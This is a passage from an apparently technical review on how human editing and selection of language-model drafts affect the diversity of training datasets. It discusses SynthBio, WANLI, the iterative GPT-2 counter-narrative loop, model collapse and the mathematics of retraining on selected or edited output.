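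| SynthBio drafts | 8,304 | 1.94 million | 0.12 | 4.8 |
| SynthBio, final | 4,692 | 0.53 million | 0.22 | 16.2 |
| WikiBio test set | 72,831 | 7.12 million | 0.21 | 19.5 |

The final set contains only about half as many different word pairs as the drafts. The share of word pairs that are unique nearly doubled after review, which brought it level with WikiBio. But that share falls as a corpus grows, and the final set has roughly a quarter as many words as the drafts, so the increase may not mean that review made the wording more varied.

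The scores can be roughly corrected for size by assuming that the number of different pairs grows as a power of the number of words. With an assumed exponent of 0.7 to 0.8, a sample of the drafts the same size as the final set would score 0.16 to 0.18, so size alone could explain about half of the improvement. A WikiBio sample of that size would score 0.35 to 0.46, well above SynthBio. The gap exists partly because SynthBio has about two biographies per person, which repeat the same names and facts, while WikiBio has one.

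Perplexity is better evidence that review helped, because it doesn't depend on how many texts a corpus contains. It rose most of the way to WikiBio's level, so the reviewed text was much less predictable than the drafts. But raters discarded 43% of the drafts, which may have been the most repetitive ones, so neither measure separates the effect of editing from the effect of discarding.

### The habits of people writing from scratch

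WANLI addresses the opposite concern, that crowd workers who write without a draft repeat themselves. It is a dataset for natural language inference (NLI), in which a system reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise implies the hypothesis (entailment), rules it out (contradiction) or does neither (neutral). For two standard datasets, SNLI and MultiNLI, crowd workers read a premise and wrote one hypothesis for each label.

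In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a simple classifier to guess the label from the hypothesis alone. Without the premise, it should have done no better than always choosing the most common label, which is right about 35% of the time. The classifier was right 67% of the time on SNLI and about 53% on MultiNLI.

The workers had taken shortcuts that revealed the labels. To contradict a premise, they often added "nobody" or "no", or said that an active person was sleeping. To write a neutral hypothesis, they added a purpose or a reason. For entailment, they replaced a specific word with a more general one, such as "dog" with "animal".

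Gururangan and colleagues suspect that SNLI's instructions encouraged some of this. The sample premise was about two dogs running through a field, and the sample hypotheses mentioned animals outdoors, puppies running to catch a stick, and pets on a couch. An example shown to every worker can act much like a shared draft. But the workers used many different shortcuts, and even the most revealing words were fairly rare.

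Small workforces make the problem worse. Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019) report in *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?* that 380 annotators wrote the 402,517 MultiNLI examples they studied. In OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, one person wrote 24% of the examples. Models were 12 to 23 points less accurate on OpenBookQA questions by annotators missing from the training data than on a random split. The effect was much smaller in MultiNLI. Still, a large dataset written from scratch may reflect the habits of only a few people.

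### WANLI's four stages

Liu and colleagues used GPT-3 to produce more of the difficult examples that crowd workers seldom wrote.

1. They trained a classifier on MultiNLI and selected the quarter of examples on which its confidence had varied most during training. They grouped each one with four others that had the same label and seemed to need similar reasoning. In one group, a 5% chance that a part has no defects implies a 95% chance that it has one.
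2. GPT-3 received each group of five and wrote new pairs on the same pattern. From the group about percentages came a pair in which 1% of seats were vacant and 99% were occupied.
3. Software removed copies and other obvious failures, then kept the half that the classifier seemed to find most ambiguous.
4. Two crowd workers independently reviewed each pair. They could label it as it stood, revise it first or discard it.

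The finished WANLI dataset has 107,885 examples, and only 3.54% of them contain a revision. The rest are GPT-3's words with a human label, so WANLI is mostly curated machine text. Workers revised more examples than this, but Liu and colleagues kept a revision only when both workers had revised the example.

They adopted this rule because workers who revised freely in pilots often reintroduced shortcuts known from human-written NLI data. Even when the instructions asked for minimal changes, many revisions greatly simplified the example. The paper doesn't give a rate for these problems, but they weaken the assumption that more editing always means more diversity. If editors share the same habits, heavy editing can replace the model's repeated patterns with theirs.

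The accepted revisions were small. About 74% left the text between one word shorter and two words longer. Many resolved an unclear pronoun, and others fixed a contradiction or an inconsistent tense.

### Better scores and new patterns

Liu and colleagues trained the same classifier, RoBERTa-large, on different datasets and tested it on examples from outside both WANLI and MultiNLI. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on three of the eight tests.

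| Training data | Examples | HANS | Adversarial NLI | NLI Diagnostics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI, all | 393,000 | 78.1 | 32.4 | 68.5 |
| MultiNLI, random sample | 103,000 | 71.2 | 29.0 | 64.7 |
| MultiNLI, most ambiguous | 103,000 | 74.9 | 32.7 | 65.0 |
| WANLI | 103,000 | 89.3 | 41.1 | 72.7 |

Training on WANLI gave better results than training on the full MultiNLI on all eight tests, although WANLI is about a quarter of the size. Of these three tests, the gain was largest on HANS, which is designed to catch classifiers that treat overlapping words as a sign of entailment. Training on the most ambiguous human-written examples from MultiNLI did not produce the same gain, so GPT-3's text seems to have added something useful.

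The MultiNLI classifier did better on MultiNLI's own test examples, where it was right about 90% of the time, compared with about 80% for the WANLI classifier. Some of that difference probably comes from the shortcuts in MultiNLI's human-written examples, which help only when the test examples contain them too.

WANLI has fewer of the known shortcuts. A classifier given only the hypothesis scored 41.6% on WANLI, compared with 49.6% on a MultiNLI sample of the same size. But WANLI also has new patterns, in which words such as "second" and "was" are linked to particular labels for no obvious reason, possibly because GPT-3 received a slightly different prompt for each label. The United States accounted for 46% of the places mentioned in WANLI, compared with 26% in MultiNLI.

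Neither project shows how training on such data affects a language model. Liu and colleagues trained classifiers that choose among three labels. These classifiers don't write answers, so they can't show a loss of diversity in writing. Yuan and colleagues used SynthBio only to test models they had trained on WikiBio. Neither team retrained the drafting model on the finished dataset.

### Where the variety in the drafts came from

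WANLI's variety probably comes in large part from its prompts. In *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text*, Proebsting and Poliak (2025) gave GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral nearly the same instructions that SNLI's crowd workers had received, and used the output without filtering or editing it. A classifier given only the hypotheses was right 86% to 96% of the time on this text, compared with 72% on the human-written SNLI.

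The training set generated with GPT-4 had about 134,000 pairs and contained the phrase "swimming in a pool" more than 10,000 times. When asked to contradict a premise about two women hiking in the wilderness, GPT-4 put them in a pool, while a crowd worker put them in the living room. The crowd worker's answer was hardly more imaginative, but people repeated a single phrase far less often.

Each WANLI prompt contained five human-written examples, and the finished dataset draws on 57,825 different groups of them. In Proebsting and Poliak's experiment, only the premise changed from one prompt to the next. The comparison is imperfect because Proebsting and Poliak used newer models tuned to follow instructions, and WANLI also filtered its drafts. But drafting for an assistant is usually closer to Proebsting and Poliak's set-up, since the model gets a user's request without a new set of human examples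 to imitate.

Editing can also break human habits when no model is involved. In *New Protocols and Negative Results for Textual Entailment Data Collection*, Bowman, Palomaki and colleagues (2020) had professional annotators write hypotheses from scratch or by editing a sentence they were given, which was either a copy of the premise or a similar sentence from Wikipedia. Each method produced 8,500 training examples.

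| | Empty box | Edit the premise | Edit a similar sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label guessed from the hypothesis alone | 57.9% | 40.4% | 45.1% |
| Average score on eight other language tasks | 72.2 | 69.6 | 70.3 |

Editing removed many of the telltale patterns, but the data was less useful for training models that then learned other tasks. It didn't save time either, as annotators took three to four minutes per prompt with every method. Bowman and colleagues suggest that open-ended writing encourages a kind of creativity that makes up for some repeated patterns, so a lower repetition score doesn't by itself show that edited data is better. The annotators also started from a different human-written sentence each time, so the experiment doesn't test the main risk of editing model drafts, which is that all the drafts come from a single source.

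WANLI succeeded even though an earlier comparison, *Asking Crowdworkers to Write Entailment Examples* (Vania and Chen, 2020), had found that labelling automatically created pairs gave no better training data than having workers write their own.

### Choosing a human baseline

Whether drafts make a dataset less diverse depends on what people would have written without them, which varies with the task and the instructions. *ChatGPT to Replace Crowdsourcing of Paraphrases for Intent Classification* (Cegin, Simko and Brusilovsky, 2023) repeated an earlier crowdsourcing study with ChatGPT in place of the workers. The task was to rephrase banking questions, such as when the bank opens.

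ChatGPT's paraphrases used 1,218 different words and the workers' used 946. ChatGPT also varied its sentence structure more, although it produced more exact duplicates. Its paraphrases were longer on average, which would raise its number of different words somewhat. In another part of the original study, workers had to avoid words that were already overused. Their vocabulary then rose to 1,487 words, a larger gain than came from replacing them with ChatGPT under the ordinary instructions. With the same banned words, ChatGPT reached 1,656.

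Human writing is a stronger baseline for diversity in longer texts. *emb-diversity* (2026) compares about 800 human essays with about 800 language-model essays on the same topics. The Vendi score for style, roughly the effective number of styles, was 3.3 for people and 1.57 for models. The scores for meaning were much closer, at 89.0 and 83.8, but both sets were written from the same prompts, so those scores may mostly reflect the variety of topics. Many demonstrations are closer to essays than to one-sentence hypotheses, so WANLI's advantage over crowd workers may not carry over to them.

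A new comparison would also need to check that its human writers did not use language models. In *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026) surveyed 100 researchers who had collected free-text answers from crowd workers. Forty-four had noticed answers written by language models, 14 of them because different workers' answers were very similar. They also cite a study in which 34% of participants on one crowdsourcing platform admitted using language models for open-ended questions. If models wrote some of the supposedly human answers, a comparison will make model-seeded editing look less harmful than it is.

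## A model retrained four times on its own edited output

The SynthBio and WANLI teams stopped once they had a finished dataset. Fanton and colleagues instead trained their drafting model, GPT-2, on the drafts people had corrected, then used the new version to write the next drafts. Over the rounds, the drafts needed less correction, and the corrected text became more repetitive.

### Drafting replies to hate speech

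The project collected counter narratives, which answer hateful posts calmly with facts and arguments. Some charities train people to write them, but hateful posts far outnumber the people who can answer them. Each item in the dataset pairs a hateful statement with a reply. Twenty experts from two organisations wrote the first 880 pairs, called V1.

The researchers fine-tuned GPT-2 on V1 and then gave it only the marker that opens a hateful statement, so the model had to produce both the statement and the reply. Three interns with two weeks of training reviewed the drafts. They accepted good pairs unchanged, edited pairs that were easy to fix and discarded the rest. They also checked facts and recorded which group each statement attacked. They were told to edit as little as possible.

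The first round ended when the reviewers had accepted 620 pairs (V2). The researchers added these to V1 and fine-tuned GPT-2 from scratch on all 1,500 pairs to draft the next round. V3, V4 and V5 each added 500 pairs. V2 is the baseline because its drafts came from a model fine-tuned only on expert-written pairs. Expert pairs made up 59% of the training data for the model that drafted V3, 44% for V4 and 35% for V5. The researchers retrained GPT-2 a fourth time, on everything up to V5, to produce drafts for a second set of experiments.

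### Less editing, more repetition

| | V2 | V3 | V4 | V5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drafts discarded | 62.7% | 64.1% | 47.3% | 39.0% |
| Drafts accepted after editing | 35.8% | 34.0% | 47.1% | 50.1% |
| Drafts accepted untouched | 1.5% | 1.9% | 5.7% | 10.9% |
| Edit effort (HTER), all accepted pairs | 0.444 | 0.406 | 0.347 | 0.271 |
| Edit effort, edited pairs only | 0.462 | 0.429 | 0.389 | 0.330 |
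| Repetition rate (0 to 100) | 3.75 | 5.00 | 5.88 | 7.96 |
| Novelty against all earlier pairs | 0.818 | 0.792 | 0.766 | 0.738 |
| Novelty against the previous round | 0.818 | 0.800 | 0.777 | 0.756 |
| Imbalance between target groups | 3.2 | 3.2 | 3.3 | 4.5 |

The loop saved reviewers a lot of work. They had to read about 1,340 drafts to collect 500 pairs at V2's acceptance rate, but about 820 at V5's. Edit effort fell by 39%. Roughly a third of that drop came from the growing number of unedited pairs, and the rest came from lighter editing of the other pairs.

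Meanwhile the repetition rate more than doubled. For replies alone, it rose from 2.44 in V2 to 5.69 in V5. In an earlier project by the same group, *Generating Counter Narratives against Online Hate Speech*, Tekiroğlu, Chung and Guerini (2020) measured rates of 2.72 for replies by experts and 4.83 for replies by crowd workers. The replies in the loop started out about as varied as the experts' and ended up more repetitive than the crowd workers'. The comparison is rough because Tekiroğlu and colleagues removed duplicate replies before measuring, which lowers their figures.

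The novelty scores suggest that the new pairs were becoming more like text the loop itself had produced, rather than more like the experts' original pairs. Novelty measured against the experts' pairs hardly changed (0.818 in V2 and 0.799 in V5), while novelty measured against the previous round fell to 0.756. Novelty measured against all earlier pairs is harder to interpret, because a new pair is more likely to resemble something in a larger collection.

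New vocabulary also became scarcer. Words new to the dataset that came from GPT-2 fell from 18.9% of the vocabulary in V2 to 5.3% in V5, and those from the reviewers fell from 10.4% to 3.3%. Fanton and colleagues point out that the model still added more new words than the reviewers did. This is little evidence about the value of human editing, though, because the reviewers were told to change as little as possible.

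### One target group takes over

By V5, more than half of the pairs were about hatred of Muslims, while Jews, migrants and disabled people appeared less and less often. The imbalance score, which is zero when all groups have equal shares, had been only 2.2 in the experts' pairs.

The prompt didn't specify which group to write about. A model that reproduced its training data exactly would keep the same mix of groups on average, but the sampling method may have favored the more common ones. At each step, GPT-2 sampled only from the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities added up to at least 90%. Suppose four groups have shares of 50%, 30%, 12% and 8% at the point where the model names one. The first three add up to 92%, so the fourth never appears, and the next model has less of it to learn from. In practice a statement can name a group in many ways, which would weaken the effect.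 Reviewers may also have accepted drafts about some groups more readily. The experiment doesn't separate these explanations.

Repetition was much worse in the statements, where it rose from 6.5 to 15.6. This matters less for demonstration data, because the statements correspond to prompts, which developers can take from real users. The repetition rate in the replies, which correspond to answers, rose by about the same factor, although some of that increase probably came from answering the same kind of statement repeatedly.

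### Which drafts reviewers left alone

The reviewers reported that the pairs they accepted without editing were short and rather stereotyped, and added little to the dataset. Two of their examples contain nearly the same reply, which objects to saying something "about an entire religion". The unedited pairs averaged 30.7 tokens, compared with 37.3 for the other accepted pairs before editing.

This remark suggests why effort and variety fell together. A short, general reply contains no statistics to check and suits almost any attack on a religious group, so a reviewer has no reason to change it. It enters the training data unchanged, and the next model becomes more likely to write it. A draft with an unusual argument and a wrong figure takes longer to review, and the reviewer may discard it. Reviewers left 4% of the accepted pairs unedited in V2 and 18% in V5.

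The link between falling edit effort and rising repetition is weaker when statements and replies are measured separately. For replies, effort fell and repetition rose in every round. For statements, both rose in V3, and effort dropped sharply only in V5, from 0.405 to 0.189, when repetition jumped.

Fanton and colleagues also measured repetition only in the finished pairs, so they could not tell whether the drafts had become more repetitive or the reviewers had removed less of the repetition. Bonaldi, Dellantonio and colleagues (2022) measured it both before and after editing in *Human-Machine Collaboration Approaches to Build a Dialogue Dataset for Hate Speech Countering*. They extended the work to longer conversations and compared models trained on 222 expert-written dialogues with models also trained on edited ones. They made the edited dialogues by joining and correcting pairs from Fanton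 and colleagues' dataset.

| Drafting model | Training data | Edit effort | Repetition in drafts | Repetition after editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DialoGPT | Expert dialogues | 0.678 | 7.8 | 4.0 |
| DialoGPT | Expert and edited dialogues | 0.408 | 8.6 | 6.1 |
| One T5 model | Expert dialogues | 0.655 | 16.7 | 5.7 |
| One T5 model | Expert and edited dialogues | 0.362 | 10.6 | 7.0 |
| Two T5 models | Expert dialogues | 0.603 | 20.7 | 5.8 |
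| Two T5 models | Expert and edited dialogues | 0.376 | 10.8 | 7.7 |

Training T5 on edited dialogues made its drafts much less repetitive, but the text after editing was more repetitive than before. The first drafts were so poor that reviewers deleted at least three-quarters of the turns and rewrote much of the rest, which removed most of the repetition. They had less reason to change the better drafts. A developer who monitors only the diversity of drafts could therefore see it improve while the dataset becomes less diverse. The experiment included only one round of retraining. Adding the edited dialogues also made the training set larger, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of edited text from the effect of more data.

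Where reviewers make their edits also affects repetition. *Countering Misinformation via Emotional Response Generation* (Russo, Kaszefski-Yaschuk and colleagues, 2023) used ChatGPT to rewrite false claims and fact-checkers' answers in the style of social media. In the emotional versions, reviewers barely changed the claims (an edit effort of 0.06), and repetition stayed at 3.9. They changed far more of the answers (0.32), where they had been told to reword or remove stock phrases such as thanks, and repetition fell from 6.8 to 4.2.

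### Four attempts to widen the data

After V5, Fanton and colleagues ran four more rounds in parallel. Each started from the same 3,000 pairs, added 500 and tested a different remedy:

- Outside statements: the model wrote replies to statements taken from an existing collection of biased social media posts, with equal numbers for each target group.
- Target labels: the training data named the group in the opening marker, and the researchers then requested pairs about each group.
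- Debate training: before training on the pairs, the model learned from 128,178 pairs of opposing arguments from Kialo, a debate website. It then replied to statements already in the dataset.
- Mixture: the model had the debate training and the labels, and replied to outside statements.

| | V4 | V5 | Outside statements | Target labels | Debate training | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repetition rate | 5.88 | 7.96 | 5.49 | 5.99 | 5.47 | 5.59 |
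| Repetition rate, replies only | 4.24 | 5.69 | 4.43 | 4.52 | 4.13 | 4.43 |
| Imbalance between groups | 3.3 | 4.5 | 2.1 | 3.1 | 2.1 | 2.1 |
| Edit effort, all accepted pairs | 0.347 | 0.271 | 0.334 | 0.366 | 0.313 | 0.350 |
| Accepted untouched | 5.7% | 10.9% | 5.1% | 3.3% | 6.4% | 4.2% |
| Discarded | 47.3% | 39.0% | 41.8% | 36.4% | 37.6% | 29.6% |

All four remedies reduced repetition and improved the balance between groups, but they required 15% to 35% more editing than in V5. Overall, results returned to about V4 levels. Labels did slightly worse than V4 on both repetition and edit effort, while outside statements and debate training did slightly better on both. No remedy brought repetition near V2's 3.75.

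Most of the improvement probably came from balancing the topics, since labels add no outside text but lowered the repetition rate by 2.0 points, compared with 2.5 for the best remedy. GPT-2 wrote pairs in long runs, and in all four rounds the researchers now showed reviewers only the first five pairs from each run, which may also have helped.

The extra editing doesn't seem to have added much variety by itself. The reviewers' new words made up 2.8% to 3.4% of the vocabulary in these rounds, about the same as in V5. The replies were also hardly more novel than V5's (0.741 to 0.745, against 0.737). Each remedy ran for only one round, so repetition might have risen again in the next.

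Some newer evidence supports bringing in outside material. *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets* (Schaffelder, 2025) found that fine-tuning on synthetic text from several sources preserved more of a model's diversity.

### Did the editing loop cause the narrowing?

Fanton and colleagues did not run a loop with unedited drafts, so we can't tell from their results whether editing slowed the narrowing or contributed to it. They also had no group of people writing new pairs from scratch over the same months. Those writers might also have run short of new replies, especially after answering hundreds of similar statements.

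Another experiment shows that a loop can lose diversity without any editors. Guo, Shang and colleagues (2023), in *The Curious Decline of Linguistic Diversity*, used OPT-350M, a model about the size of the GPT-2 version in Fanton and colleagues' loop. They trained the first version on human text and each of the next five only on the output of the version before. In news summaries, the share of unique three-word sequences fell from 68.5% for the first version to 49.2% for the sixth. In stories, it was 70.6% for the human text, 44.2% for the first version and 38.6% for the sixth, so most of the loss came in the first step. Variety of meaning stayed fairly stable.

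Guo and colleagues then discarded the 20% of stories that a classifier rated least acceptable as English. Diversity fell considerably faster, probably because such filters favour common phrasing. Fanton and colleagues' reviewers discarded between 39% and 64% of drafts. Their choice of what to discard may have reduced diversity more than their edits did, and the edits may even have increased it.

*Fine-tuning with HED-IT* (Occhipinti, Marchi and colleagues, 2024) is the best test of editing against no editing. The researchers trained models of three sizes on either the original or the edited versions of Italian dialogues, most of them written or rewritten by ChatGPT. Editing lowered the dialogues' repetition rate from 3.79 to 2.97, but it didn't reliably make the models less repetitive. The two smaller models were less repetitive when trained on edited text (1.43 instead of 1.53, and 1.71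 instead of 2.02), but the largest, with 12 billion parameters, was more repetitive (1.78 instead of 1.49). Small differences may not mean much, because the researchers generated only 100 dialogues per model and used a setting that penalised repeated words.

The closest evidence for the missing comparison with human writing comes from translation. *Post-editese* (2019) reports that translations made by correcting machine output had a less varied vocabulary than translations people wrote from scratch. The corrected versions fell between raw machine output and human work. A translator has to keep the meaning of the source, so this result can't show whether ideas are lost. Still, it suggests that human writers would have produced more varied wording than the loop did. They would also have been slower. In a small timing test by Occhipinti and colleagues, one annotator edited 39 dialogues an hour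 but wrote only 17.

### No modern replication

Nobody seems to have repeated the full loop with a modern model. The same research group switched to ChatGPT in 2023 and stopped retraining the drafting model, though its later projects still used editors. Li and colleagues note that studies of homogenization have rarely examined whether a person's contribution survives later AI steps.

GPT-2 is a weak stand-in for current models. In the main loop, Fanton and colleagues fine-tuned it on at most 3,000 short pairs, and its drafts were so bad that reviewers discarded many of them. A stronger model would probably produce more varied arguments if asked to, but reviewers would also accept more of its drafts unedited, and in this experiment the unedited drafts were the least original.

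Newer experiments without human editors had mixed results. In *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026), Qwen3-8B wrote templates for turning passages into its own training data, and the templates converged on a few formats within five iterations. The forum post *iterative finetuning is mostly idempotent* reports that repeated fine-tuning does not generally exaggerate a model's traits. The text did lose some coherence, especially under supervised fine-tuning (SFT).

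Human refinement can also make a loop's output more varied. For *MDIT-Bench* (2025), a test of hidden bias in AI models, people selected and refined a model's questions, then put them into the prompt as examples for later rounds. The questions went from vague phrases about lacking confidence to concrete situations such as holding public office or visiting a museum. This is a single illustrative case, and no model was retrained, but the reviewers were trying to improve the questions rather than change as little as possible.

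The closest industrial parallel is Meta's pipeline. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* describes six rounds in which annotators compared and sometimes edited answers from the latest models. As the models improved, Meta gave annotators more complex prompts in areas where the models still lagged. Harder prompts should keep drafts from becoming too easy to approve, as GPT-2's replies had by V5.

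## The mathematics of retraining on selected or edited output

The reviewers in Fanton and colleagues' study both chose among drafts and edited them, but mathematical models of retraining can treat selection and editing separately. In these models, selection alone drives the retrained model towards whatever people like best, even if they prefer it only slightly. Editing counteracts this only to the extent that editors write something the draft did not suggest to them.

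### Model collapse without human selection

The theory began with training loops that involved no people. Model collapse is the decline that follows when each version of a model trains on the output of the version before. *When and How Human Curation Backfires* (Zhang, Wei and Zhang, 2026) summarises the best-known result, by Shumailov and colleagues, which is that indiscriminate training of this kind causes irreversible defects and the tails of the distribution disappear. The tails disappear partly by chance. If a kind of answer makes up 0.2% of a model's output, a sample of 500 answers has a 37% chance of containing none, in which case the next model has no examples of it to learn from.

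*Machine-generated text detection prevents language model collapse* (2025) reports that leaving out unlikely words during sampling, as Fanton and colleagues did, can make models repetitive. Sampling from the full distribution can instead produce verbose text with little resemblance to human writing.

*Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) calls collapse inevitable when models train only on synthetic data. The usual remedy is to keep the human data. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) found that models avoid collapse if each round's output is added to the original data instead of replacing it. The error stays bounded even though the human share of the training set falls towards zero. *Position* (2025) concludes that a fixed share of real data is sufficient for stability but not necessary.

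*Strong Model Collapse* (2024) is more pessimistic, concluding that the damage generally persists in mixed data unless the synthetic share shrinks to zero. The disagreement is partly about what counts as collapse. The paper compares a model trained on mixed data with one trained on the same amount of purely real data, and the first can do worse without its error growing forever. It counts data as synthetic if its distribution differs from that of the real data, so edited drafts would count if, as a collection, they differed from what people write unaided.

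Neither result settles whether diversity is lost. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* studies unlimited growth in error and distinguishes it from collapse onto one or a few kinds of output.

### Picking the best of several drafts

*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) adds human choice to the retraining loop. One of its examples is Midjourney, an image generator that offers four pictures for each request. The pictures users chose to enlarge went into a public dataset.

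In their model of the process, a generator produces K answers independently and a person picks one. The probability of picking answer x_k is

P(x_k) = e^r(x_k) / (e^r(x₁) + … + e^r(x_K))

where r(x) is the reward, a measure of how much people like the answer. The next model trains only on the picks, and the theory assumes that it learns their distribution exactly. If p_t is the distribution in round t, then

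p_t₊₁(x) = p_t(x) × H(x)

where H(x) is the average of K × e^r(x) / (e^r(x) + the sum of e^r over the other K − 1 answers). When K is large, that denominator is close to K times the average value of e^r. The K cancels, which leaves

p_t₊₁(x) = p_t(x) × e^r(x) / (average of e^r under p_t)

Each round therefore multiplies the probability of every answer by its e^r, then rescales the results so that they add up to one.

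Suppose a model has learned the mix of poems from the earlier invented example: 50% couplets, 30% limericks and 20% free verse. Annotators mildly prefer couplets, with e^r = 2 for couplets and 1 for the other forms. Given a poem in couplets and a limerick, they would pick the couplets two times out of three.

| | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Couplets | 0.500 | 0.667 | 0.800 | 0.889 |
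| Limericks | 0.300 | 0.200 | 0.120 | 0.067 |
| Free verse | 0.200 | 0.133 | 0.080 | 0.044 |
| Average of e^r | 1.50 | 1.67 | 1.80 | 1.89 |
| Variance of e^r | 0.25 | 0.22 | 0.16 | 0.10 |
| Effective number of forms | 2.8 | 2.4 | 1.9 | 1.5 |

The odds of a couplet double every round, and after ten rounds couplets make up 99.9% of the poems. No annotator wanted this result, since each would still have picked the limerick a third of the time.

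The average of e^r rises each round by its variance divided by its current average, which is 0.25 / 1.50, or 0.17, in the first round. Selection can raise the average only while rewards differ, and it eventually removes those differences. Ferbach and colleagues prove that, for any K of two or more, the expected value of e^r rises each round by at least (K − 1)/K times its variance, divided by the maximum value of e^r. They also prove that in the long run the expected value reaches that maximum and the variance vanishes.

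Only the variance in reward has to disappear, though. Answers that tie for the highest reward keep their original proportions relative to each other. If annotators liked limericks exactly as much as couplets, the loop would end with 62.5% couplets, 37.5% limericks and no free verse.

Offering fewer drafts slows the process, because H(x) can never exceed K. With two drafts per prompt, couplets rise from 0.50 to 0.58 in the first round, compared with 0.67 for an unlimited number of drafts. With five, the number Baichuan's annotators ranked, they reach 0.64, which is most of the unlimited effect.

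Ferbach and colleagues also found a link to preference training. After t rounds with large K, the model's distribution is proportional to p₀(x) × e^(t × r(x)), where p₀ is the starting model. The RLHF solution from the same starting model is proportional to p₀(x) × e^(r(x)/β), where β is the weight of the KL penalty. The two distributions match when β = 1/t. A developer who only runs SFT on the drafts annotators prefer is therefore doing a kind of preference training, and each additional round has the same effect as weakening the penalty for drifting from the original model.

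The main experiments used small pictures in ten classes, such as planes and ships. When the reward was a classifier's confidence that a picture showed a plane, the model came to produce almost nothing but planes over ten rounds. Another experiment rewarded pictures that the classifier could place confidently in any class. This reward was not tied to a particular class, but some classes are easier to recognise, and the class shares became steadily more unequal. Annotators who judge drafts for quality could have the same effect if some forms are easier to write well.

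*Break Step* (2026) reports comparable evidence for text. In each round, language models of 1 to 4 billion parameters continued 4,200 prompts, a quality filter kept 2,100 of the continuations, and a fresh copy of the original model was trained on them. Lexical diversity fell at quite different speeds, fastest in models such as StableLM-3B and slowest in SmolLM2-1.7B. The filter was automatic, and these loops also lose variety through sampling, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of selection.

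### Fresh human data as an anchor

Suppose that a share α of each round's training data comes from a fixed reference distribution, such as text that people wrote unaided. The update becomes

p_t₊₁(x) = α × p_ref(x) + (1 − α) × p_t(x) × e^r(x) / (average of e^r under p_t)

If half of each round's poems come from the original mix, couplets go from 0.50 to 0.58, 0.62 and 0.63. They settle where the share p no longer changes:

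p = 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 2p / (1 + p)

The solution is p = 0.64. Limericks keep 22% and free verse 14%, so the effective number of forms is 2.4 instead of one. The annotators' preference still has an effect, but that effect is bounded.

Zhao, Fu and Pham (2025), in *Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation*, give a general formula for this settling point when K is very large. If the starting model can already produce the best-liked answers, any positive share of reference data is enough for the loop to settle. For small K, they could prove that the loop settles only when α is above (K − 1)/K, so reference data must make up more than half the total with two drafts and more than 80% with five. It is not known whether loops with less reference data always settle. They do in the poem example, where couplets settle at 0.58 with two drafts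 and exactly half the data from the original mix.

Reference data also protects a loop from small errors in the reward. Zhao and colleagues show that without it, an arbitrarily small change in reward can produce an entirely different outcome. For example, if e^r is 2.00 for couplets and 1.99 for limericks, a loop without reference data ends with only couplets. If the two values are swapped, perhaps because the annotators' guidelines were slightly reworded, it ends with only limericks. When half the data comes from the original mix, couplets settle at about 54% in both cases.

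Accumulating data alone is a weaker protection. Suppose that each round adds a batch of selected poems the same size as the original dataset, and the model trains on everything so far. The share of couplets then rises to 0.58, 0.63 and 0.67 in the first three rounds and 0.78 after ten. This is far slower than when each batch replaces the last, but couplets keep gaining because the original poems are a shrinking share of the total. Accumulation keeps error bounded in ordinary model collapse, but it would only delay the narrowing that comes from selection. Limiting that narrowing permanently requires new human text in every round or a fixed weight on the old text.

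Developers who don't know which of their text is human-written could use a detector to estimate it. *Machine-generated text detection prevents language model collapse* describes resampling the training data based on a detector's predictions. This prevented collapse in GPT-2 and SmolLM2, and models trained on equal amounts of human and synthetic text did better than those trained on the human text alone. The method would be less reliable for edited drafts, since the *Beemo* results show that some detectors have trouble distinguishing them from independent human writing.

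### Editing as a source of fresh text

The same equation can describe editing. What follows is an illustration, not a published result. Suppose that annotators first pick among drafts as before, and editors then replace a share ε of the text with text from their own distribution, q:

p_t₊₁ = ε × q + (1 − ε) × (distribution of the picked drafts)

ε now takes the place of α, and the editors are the source of fresh human data. If they would write the original mix of poems when left alone, the settling points are:

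| Share replaced (ε) | Where couplets settle | Comparison with *Beemo* |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.57 | Average edit |
| 0.40 | 0.69 | Top of the recommended range |
| 0.20 | 0.82 | Bottom of the recommended range |
| 0.05 | 0.95 | |
| 0 | 1.00 | |

Without selection, the equation implies that the gap between the model and its editors shrinks by a factor of 1 − ε every round. A model that starts with 80% couplets, and whose editors replace 30% of the text, would produce 55% couplets after five rounds. Even light editing by independent writers would eventually restore the full variety of the writers' own work.

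A single ε is a weak measure for edited drafts, because fresh human data replaces whole answers, whereas an editor replaces parts of an answer and may keep its form, as with the sheep poem in *Beemo*. Each feature of a text therefore has its own ε, which may be close to zero for form and much higher for factual claims. Edit effort measures only the ε for wording.

The editors' own distribution, q, matters as much as how much they change, ε, because the loop settles near q whether q is broad or narrow. If three interns write all the replacements, or if editors share the habits that WANLI's annotators showed in pilots, q is narrow and a larger ε brings the model closer to it.

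Gillman, Freeman and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Correcting Self-Consuming Loops for Generative Model Training*, published a close relative of this model. They define a correction of strength γ as

corrected distribution = (p + γ × p*) / (1 + γ)

where p* is the best distribution that the model could learn from the real data. This is the editing equation without selection, with ε = γ/(1 + γ), so γ = 1 corresponds to replacing half. They describe fresh human data as a special case of correction. Under certain conditions, they prove that correction makes the loop exponentially more stable, because it divides the factor by which errors carry over from one round to the next by 1 + γ.

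Gillman and colleagues trained a model to generate human movement and used a physics simulator to correct its output. After 50 rounds, the model retrained on uncorrected output produced movements that no longer matched its instructions or the laws of physics. The model retrained on corrected output avoided collapse, even with as much synthetic as real data. But the proof assumes an ideal corrector that moves the output towards the whole target distribution, including rare kinds. A person who fixes errors in poems written in couplets doesn't do this, because they don't turn some of the poems into limericks. Gillman and colleagues judged that having people fix mistakes by hand would not scale.

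### Editors who change less, or follow the draft

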